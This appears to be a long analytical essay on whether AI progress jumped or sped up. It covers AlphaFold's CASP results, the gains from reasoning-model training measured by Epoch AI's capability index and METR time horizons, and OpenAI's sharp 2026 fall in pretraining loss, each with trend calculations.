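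Researchers had tried to use this clue since the 1990s, but they examined one pair of positions at a time. If position 10 touches position 50, and position 50 touches position 90, then positions 10 and 90 may change together without touching. From about 2010, new statistical methods let researchers analyze all the pairs at once, which made it much easier to separate direct contacts from indirect correlations.

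Researchers next turned to neural networks, which were first used to predict contacts at CASP in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The larger advance came around 2016, when Jinbo Xu's group and others applied convolutional networks with residual connections, a design from image recognition, to the whole table of amino-acid pairs.

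CASP tested contact predictions separately, which gave specialists an underlying measure of progress. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that the test covers only pairs of amino acids at least 24 positions apart, and only each method's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids in the chain. For a chain of 200 amino acids, that means 40 predictions, of which the best method in 2014 would have got about 11 right and the best in 2018 about 28.

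| Year | Best team's median GDT on hard targets | Average GDT of the best models on hard targets | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | 27% |
| 2016 | about 40 | 52.9 | 47% |
| 2018 | 59 | 65.7 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 | about 85 | no noticeable change |

The contact figures and the averages for 2016 and 2018 come from CASP. The averages are higher than the best team's median in those years because they use the best model for each target from any team. The 2020 figure in that column is the organisers' trend line for difficult targets, so it is only roughly comparable. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best team's score for 2016, and DeepMind gives it for 2020.

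Some of the progress required no new method. AlQuraishi noticed that even programs unchanged since 2016 did better in 2018, apparently because the sequence databases had grown. By his estimate, the best score on hard targets rose about as much from 2014 to 2016 as it did when DeepMind entered in 2018. All of this progress was public, but few people outside the field paid attention, and the earlier rise produced few if any headlines.

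### The first AlphaFold

Most methods before 2018 predicted whether two amino acids were in contact, usually meaning less than 8 ångströms apart. Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* how the first AlphaFold predicted distances instead. For each pair of amino acids, its network assigned a probability to each of a range of distances. The system turned these probabilities into a score that was low when a structure's distances were likely, then adjusted the chain step by step to lower the score.

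Xu had independently published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results, but it kept only the most likely distance for each pair. DeepMind's team had started with more complicated folding procedures and discovered halfway through the contest that simple adjustment worked as well.

AlphaFold came first, although it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi credited about half of its improvement to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network. He also thought that Xu's distances, combined with the folding software of Yang Zhang's second-placed group, might have rivalled AlphaFold. But academic groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so nobody combined the two. A field that shares its methods every two years will also seem to advance in steps, even if its laboratories make steady progress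 in between.

### How AlphaFold 2 worked

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced almost all of AlphaFold's design. Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, had reduced the related sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of positions changed together. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves. For a protein of 200 amino acids with 1,000 known relatives, one can picture its data as two tables, one with a row for each sequence and a column for each position, and another with an entry for each of the 200 × 200 pairs of positions.

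The network used attention, the weighting mechanism at the centre of the transformer, to update both tables and pass information between them. If it found evidence in the sequences that positions 30 and 150 change together, it could become more confident that they are close, which could affect how it weighted the sequences in the next round. A second network then turned the result into positions for all the atoms. According to *AlphaFold 2 is here*, the system fed the finished structure and both tables back to the start and repeated the process to refine its prediction.

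DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 end to end. It had trained the first AlphaFold's network to predict distances, and a separate procedure built the structure. With AlphaFold 2, it used errors in the final structure to adjust the parameters all the way back to the input. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end system for the 2018 contest, but it performed poorly, partly because it did not use correlated mutations. As with the transformer, several of AlphaFold 2's main ideas already existed in some form, but nobody else had combined them.

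In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi ranked the use of raw sequences as the most important change, end-to-end training second, and templates (known structures of related proteins) last. This was an informed guess, since DeepMind had not yet published its method. The contest results support one part of it, the low ranking of templates. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) that scores fell only from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest, so it made little difference whether a target had a relative of known structure.

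More compute does not explain the jump either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs, which it called modest by the standards of large models. Public databases held decades of experimental results, which looks like an overhang that a better design could exploit. Growth in the data would not soon have solved the problem by itself, because new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, as AlQuraishi had pointed out in 2018.

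### The size of the two jumps

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all targets. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. Other groups did better on only four of the 96 targets. How many years of progress this represents depends heavily on the earlier trend.

AlQuraishi found that the first AlphaFold's gain on hard targets in 2018 was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. One contest's worth of progress was expected, so AlphaFold was 0.8 contests, or 1.6 years, ahead of the trend. The decade before 2012 is useless as a baseline because scores barely rose, so the result depends heavily on the exact rate assumed. If scores had been rising by 0.5 points a year, the 19-point gain of 2018 would be 36 years ahead of the trend, and at 0.1 points a year it would be 188 years ahead.

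For 2020, the best team's median on hard targets had risen from 40 to 59 in the previous two years, or 9.5 points a year. That trend predicted 78, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87:

(87 − 78) ÷ 9.5 ≈ 0.9 years

As with ImageNet, a raw score understates progress near the top of the scale. One can instead use the distance from a perfect score, which fell from 60 points in 2016 to 41 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. If it had kept falling at the 2016 to 2018 percentage rate, it would have been 28 in 2020 and would not have reached 13 until 2024.

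Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives scores over a longer period, for all targets together. The best median score was 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, then barely changed until the first AlphaFold raised it by more than 10%, to at least 66, in 2018. If the 2018 score was 66, the best median rose by an average of 0.8 points a year from 1994 to 2018. At that rate, it would have reached AlphaFold 2's score about 31 years later than it did.

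| Jump | Targets | Earlier trend | Raw score | Logarithm of distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hard | 2012–2016 | 1.6 years | – |
| 2018 | All | 1994–2016 | 8 years | 11 years |
| 2020 | Hard | 2016–2018 | 0.9 years | 4 years |
| 2020 | All | 1994–2018 | 31 years | 79 years |

AlphaFold 2 passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity when measured against the long trend, but not against the short one. Neither baseline is good. The long trend combines a stagnant period with the faster progress that correlated mutations had made possible, so it understates how quickly the field was moving by 2018. The short trend is based on a single change, and the first AlphaFold accounted for much of it.

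### Who expected it

A specialist's forecast offers another baseline, because it can take into account why progress had stalled and resumed. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that if the new trend continued, the problem of predicting the overall shapes of most proteins might be solved in four years. He saw no real reason to assume it would, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, and he suspected that people had left the conference a little too optimistic.

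He did not publish a forecast for getting the details right as well, but recalled in 2020 that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years before that. This is one person's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own error, and the figure seems a better guide than either extreme in the table. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80. He wrote of the true figure, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

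He rejected the popular comparison of AlphaFold 2 with AlexNet. He thought the field's equivalent of AlexNet was Xu's 2016 work, and that AlphaFold 2 was more like having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, write that no one was prepared for the result. One assessor remarked that the anonymous team was either close to solving the problem or cheating. As a test, Lupas's group submitted a protein whose structure it had failed to determine for almost a decade, despite having the experimental data. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80 and let the group solve the structure readily. The next-best models scored about 55 and had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help much, so a gain of about 25 points on a continuous scale was enough to make the predictions useful.

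Their surprise is understandable. The precision of contact predictions nearly tripled from 2014 to 2018 but hardly changed from 2018 to 2020, so anyone who relied on it would have expected little progress in the 2020 contest. Many specialists had also assumed that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP had run a separate category based on that assumption since 2008, and that no method in it came close to the accuracy AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

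By 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers roughly matched the best results of 2018. Without DeepMind, the 2020 contest would have shown another substantial improvement, but predictions would not have come close to experimental accuracy.

### What remained unsolved

The organisers called the 2020 result a solution for single proteins. The result did not cover how a chain folds, how a protein moves, or how it changes when it meets other molecules. Most proteins work in groups, and predictions of these complexes improved little in 2020. They caught up in 2022, when CASP found that the accuracy of predicted contact surfaces between proteins had almost doubled. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reported that the most successful approaches that year all incorporated AlphaFold.

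AlQuraishi expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost comes later, in biological testing and development. The effect on the supply of structures came much sooner. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe a still larger open collection made with another system, ESMFold2.

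The seventeenth contest ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes of immune molecules. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The report gives rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy has improved since 2020.

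General-purpose AI systems still depend on the databases that made AlphaFold possible. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without it.

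## Reasoning models and the faster trend after 2024

The protein-folding contest takes place every two years, which makes it hard to tell a jump from a change in pace. Companies release language models every few weeks, so their scores can show the difference. In 2024 those scores began to rise about twice as fast, around the time OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

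### How reasoning training works

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes. Writing out steps lets it do more calculation on a problem and keep partial results in the text. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Each of these steps is easier than producing 408 at once.

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, but it does not reward the model for getting the answer right. In reasoning training, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks the final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its procedure, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

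advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to label which steps were good.

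If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts will get at least one right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, compared with 57% for a model that succeeds on 10%. Reasoning training therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Years of progress in pretraining produced such models, even when the improvement was too small for users to notice.

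### What outsiders could read before o1

Most of the ideas behind reasoning models were public by 2023. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model a few worked solutions before asking it a question. Eight examples raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%. The technique did little for small models.

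Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method for training a model on its own successful reasoning. The model wrote solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 10.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. These scores were too low to interest anyone but specialists.

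In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to check each step of a model's solution. People labelled 800,000 such steps for correctness, and the researchers trained a second network on the labels to judge new steps. When this network chose the best of many attempts at each of a set of competition problems, its choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a network trained only on whether final answers were correct.

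Outsiders did not know how well reinforcement learning would work at a much larger scale. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics, but did not describe the method. When OpenAI released early versions of o1 on 12 September 2024, it published a chart in which scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose steadily with the compute used, both during reinforcement learning and while answering. The chart left out the amounts of compute. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training recipe.

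DeepSeek published a method for training a reasoning model on 20 January 2025, with its model R1. It had started from its existing language model, V3, and applied reinforcement learning with simple checks on the answers and their format. The experimental version's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, as Lightman's work might suggest, but reported that this did not succeed. It had published the central formula of the simpler method in a mathematics paper almost a year earlier.

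The extra training for R1 took about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of the compute used to train V3, according to data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. On the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, R1 scored 139.7 and V3 133.1. At the rate of earlier models, that improvement would have taken about a year, but DeepSeek released the two less than a month apart. The comparison may understate the gain, because V3 had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

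The timing of the public reaction was again a poor guide to technical progress. R1 scored 3 points below the full version of o1, released a month earlier, but it was open and cheap. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reconsidered how much computing power AI would need.

### A tenfold gain, at least on some tests

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute the new method was worth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the compute used to train them. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain,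 was about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Estimates from Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10.

A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024. Ho and Berg think it plausible that reasoning training was a larger improvement than the transformer, at least on these tests. This is consistent with Ho's earlier estimate that the transformer was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, but not with the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later calculated.

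Counting only training compute also overstates the progress of reasoning models, because they use more compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off. Switching it on multiplied the text by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to this longer thinking, so a tenfold gain would come from a factor of about 3 from each.

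They had few models to work with and had to guess which ones shared the same pretraining, so the figure of ten is rough. The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Mathematics improved greatly, but creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken hardly improved.

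### A small step and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had changed pace on four measures. For each, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to older results and checked how well they predicted newer ones. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

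The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

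An update by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, makes it possible to separate the step from the slope. The best models without reasoning training gained about 6 ECI points a year, and the best reasoning models gained 14. On the day OpenAI released the first versions of o1, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6:

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 points a year ≈ 0.7 years

The step was therefore equal to about nine months of earlier progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Even that is uncertain, because Epoch AI's expected ranges for new models on the two lines overlap on that date. The steeper slope mattered more on this index. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, about 18 points above where the older line would have been if it had continued. The original step accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap, and the faster rate for the rest.

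The date of the speed-up is harder to establish. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two lines to the best scores and placed the change in April 2024, five months before o1, with a 90% confidence interval ending in August 2024. These dates don't necessarily rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the method required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden step. When extended, the lines from the September 2026 update cross in February 2024, so a step and a steeper slope that both began with o1 could look like a bend several months earlier.

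Hardly anyone noticed the faster trend as it began. In early 2024, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that one can write as:

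chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With *h* = 2 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

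In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives examples of how long different tasks take people. Picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a neural network in which somebody has scrambled the numbers that represent words takes an engineer about eight hours.

METR's original task set gave these results for some leading models:

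| Model | Release | Reasoning training | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | No | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 minutes |

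The first reasoning model, o1-preview, did not produce a jump in the record. Its time horizon was 19% longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 12 weeks earlier, whereas the earlier trend predicted an increase of about 35% over that period. The improvement was much larger compared with OpenAI's models without reasoning training, which had reached only about 9 minutes.

Growth in the horizon sped up. METR first reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought the horizon might rise much faster, perhaps to eight hours by then, and noted that even large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps.

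METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and estimated the trend again:

| Period covered | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. METR then found a statistical mistake, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A later METR fit, reproduced in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the correction barely changed the longer trends.

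In November 2026 METR extended the test again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

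#### How far to trust the acceleration

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the time people needed. The best models' horizons moved through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the speed-up in 2024 probably comes from how the horizon is measured.

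That can't explain the growth since then, which was entirely above the easy stretch. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. The estimate for Opus 4.5 could be wrong by a factor of two.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for them in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the trend. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time, but the published data are not enough to check this.

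*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more general objection. The size of an ECI point depends on statistical assumptions, and researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. The ECI and METR's measure could therefore be distorted in the same way, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of a faster trend. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio of the two slopes. But progress on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index also sped up, and the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML fits the explanation that training on checkable tasks drove the change.

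### Why progress sped up

The simplest explanation is that companies had found a new stage of training that they could enlarge with little extra compute. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, released four months earlier. Companies can sustain such growth only while the stage is small. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the new total by another 83%, and a third multiplies it by more than five.

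Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up the pace for one or two years at most. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) therefore predicts that progress will return to its earlier rate in 2026 or 2027. It calculates that two years of faster growth would make time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise be, putting them roughly two years ahead of the earlier trend.

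The same post mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that higher spending at run time drove most of the improvement. In that case progress would also slow, because companies can't keep multiplying the cost of each answer. Ho and Berg's results suggest that run-time spending is at most part of the explanation, since about half of the gain remained when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking was off. The effects of training and run-time spending are also hard to separate, because training teaches a model to use a long chain of steps well.

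A lasting increase would need a cause that does not run out so soon, such as AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. Interest in this possibility grew in November 2026, when a heavily redacted METR study said that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In reply, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared the ECI scores of individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company had sped up once and was setting most of the records after its own change, rather than the leading edge of the whole field speeding up twice.

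Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration, which came a year later, could not also be an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough in 2024 to have caused it.

Epoch AI's published scores broadly support the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from July 2023 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The scores also show that adopting reasoning training was not enough by itself to sustain faster growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model to use it, scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor of four months earlier, but Anthropic's best score rose by only 5 points in the seven months after that. Sustained faster growth came later, as one would expect if it depended on scaling up the training. But coding agents were also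 improving quickly in late 2025, so the timing doesn't rule them out as a cause.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the faster rate comes from enlarging a small stage of training, it should fall once that stage takes up a large share of the budget. The faster period would then look like a single jump spread over several years. By June 2026 that jump was already worth almost three years of progress on the ECI at the old rate. If AI systems are speeding up research, the rate should hold or rise further. Up to June 2026, the best scores stayed close to the faster trend line and did not yet show the slowdown predicted by the first explanation.

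## The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

Growth in capability scores sped up in 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss did not fall steeply until early 2026. It had barely moved while reasoning training raised the company's benchmark scores. Outsiders first saw the loss figures on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published them in the hope that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

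### What OpenAI measured

The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The company tested each on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. These were base models, which have only been through pretraining, so the figures exclude anything that reinforcement learning added. The losses aren't comparable with losses on other text, such as the loss of 2.2 at which Du and colleagues' small models began to answer exam questions.

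Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, but raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the piece of code that came next. The table lists this probability beside the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss, as reported by 苏 (2026) in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* and by overfeed.news (2026) in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*.

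| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right piece | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (forecast) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

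Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the typical probability given to each piece of the real code rose by only 7 percentage points. But the probabilities of successive pieces multiply, so over 100 pieces the later model typically gives the real code a probability about 3.3 million (*e*¹⁵) times higher than GPT-4 does. The same multiplication makes the success rate on long tasks rise abruptly, although predicting somebody else's code exactly is a different skill from writing code that works.

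It is also unclear how much further the loss can fall. Some of it is irreducible, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows how much. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the irreducible loss for this code were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3.

### The results in mathematics

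OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, according to 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. 苏 adds that some solved problems the researchers had thought about for years, and that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for them.

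The outside world saw this progress through a series of proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in his post *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. Theoretical computer scientists had worked on the conjecture for more than twenty years. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problems exactly.

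Outsiders have to guess which model on the chart produced which result. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) infers from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The link between the Unique Games proof and a loss of 0.76 is also a guess, based on timing.

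A loss of 0.76 is not clearly a threshold at which mathematical research becomes possible, because the model that reached it had probably also had far more reinforcement learning than its predecessors. Reinforcement learning alone had already transformed mathematical performance. 虎嗅 cites Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who recalls that models began to get nearly perfect scores on the AIME contest in December 2024, when OpenAI's losses were still around 0.90. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give an old base model the same reinforcement learning as a new one and test both on the same open problems.

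The speed of the fall also makes the change look sharper. At the pace of 2026, the loss takes about three months to go from 0.80 to 0.76, which would have taken almost two years at the pace of the preceding years. Even if mathematical ability improved smoothly as loss fell, researchers would have seen almost two years' worth of improvement in about three months.

### How sharp the break was

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Such a wide range is unsurprising with so few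 models.

One can convert this into years of earlier progress. If the two lines meet at the break and the new rate is *k* times the old one, then after *t* years:

lead over the old trend = (*k* − 1) × *t*

By November 2026, nine months after the break, the lead was about 4.6 years with *k* = 7.1, a little over 2 years with *k* = 4, and almost 7 years with *k* = 10. All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the lead built up over several models, so this is so far a change of slope and not a discontinuity. The lead will keep growing for as long as the faster rate lasts.

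The old trend is a questionable baseline, however, because OpenAI's progress before 2026 was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 with a loss of about 0.876. GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier.

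From GPT-4 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. The rate since February is less than four times that average. The recent fall stands out in large part because the loss had moved so little in the years before.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the chart as evidence that pretraining had continued to improve while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. The 2026 models support this view. But OpenAI's losses look very much like a plateau for most of 2023 to 2025, so people who said at the time that its pretraining had stalled were largely right.

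### Why the loss fell faster

#### A backlog of research and compute

gw argues that public information explains most of the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the point where the loss began to fall faster. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that.

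On this account, OpenAI first solved the problems that had blocked larger training runs, then applied the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and finally used computing power that had been growing all along. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was time for one or more further increases in scale, perhaps overlapping. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

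A rough calculation supports the idea of a backlog. In the scaling law fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048. If that law held for OpenAI's code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would require

(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 43

times as much compute as GPT-4 used, or better methods worth the same amount. At Ho and colleagues' rate of one halving every 8 to 9 months, better methods would have been worth between 30 and 45 times over the 44 months from GPT-4 to November 2026, even before counting any increase in the size of training runs.

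The near match is partly luck. The 2020 law was fitted to different text and has no floor on the loss, and adding one would make the required factor larger. Ho and colleagues' rate may also not apply to OpenAI. Still, the calculation suggests that the models of late 2026 are roughly as good as steady progress since GPT-4 would have made them. It doesn't explain why so little of that progress showed up before 2026.

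Pachocki gives a similar explanation. According to 苏, he attributes the faster fall mainly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only a small part of it to AI systems automating the work.

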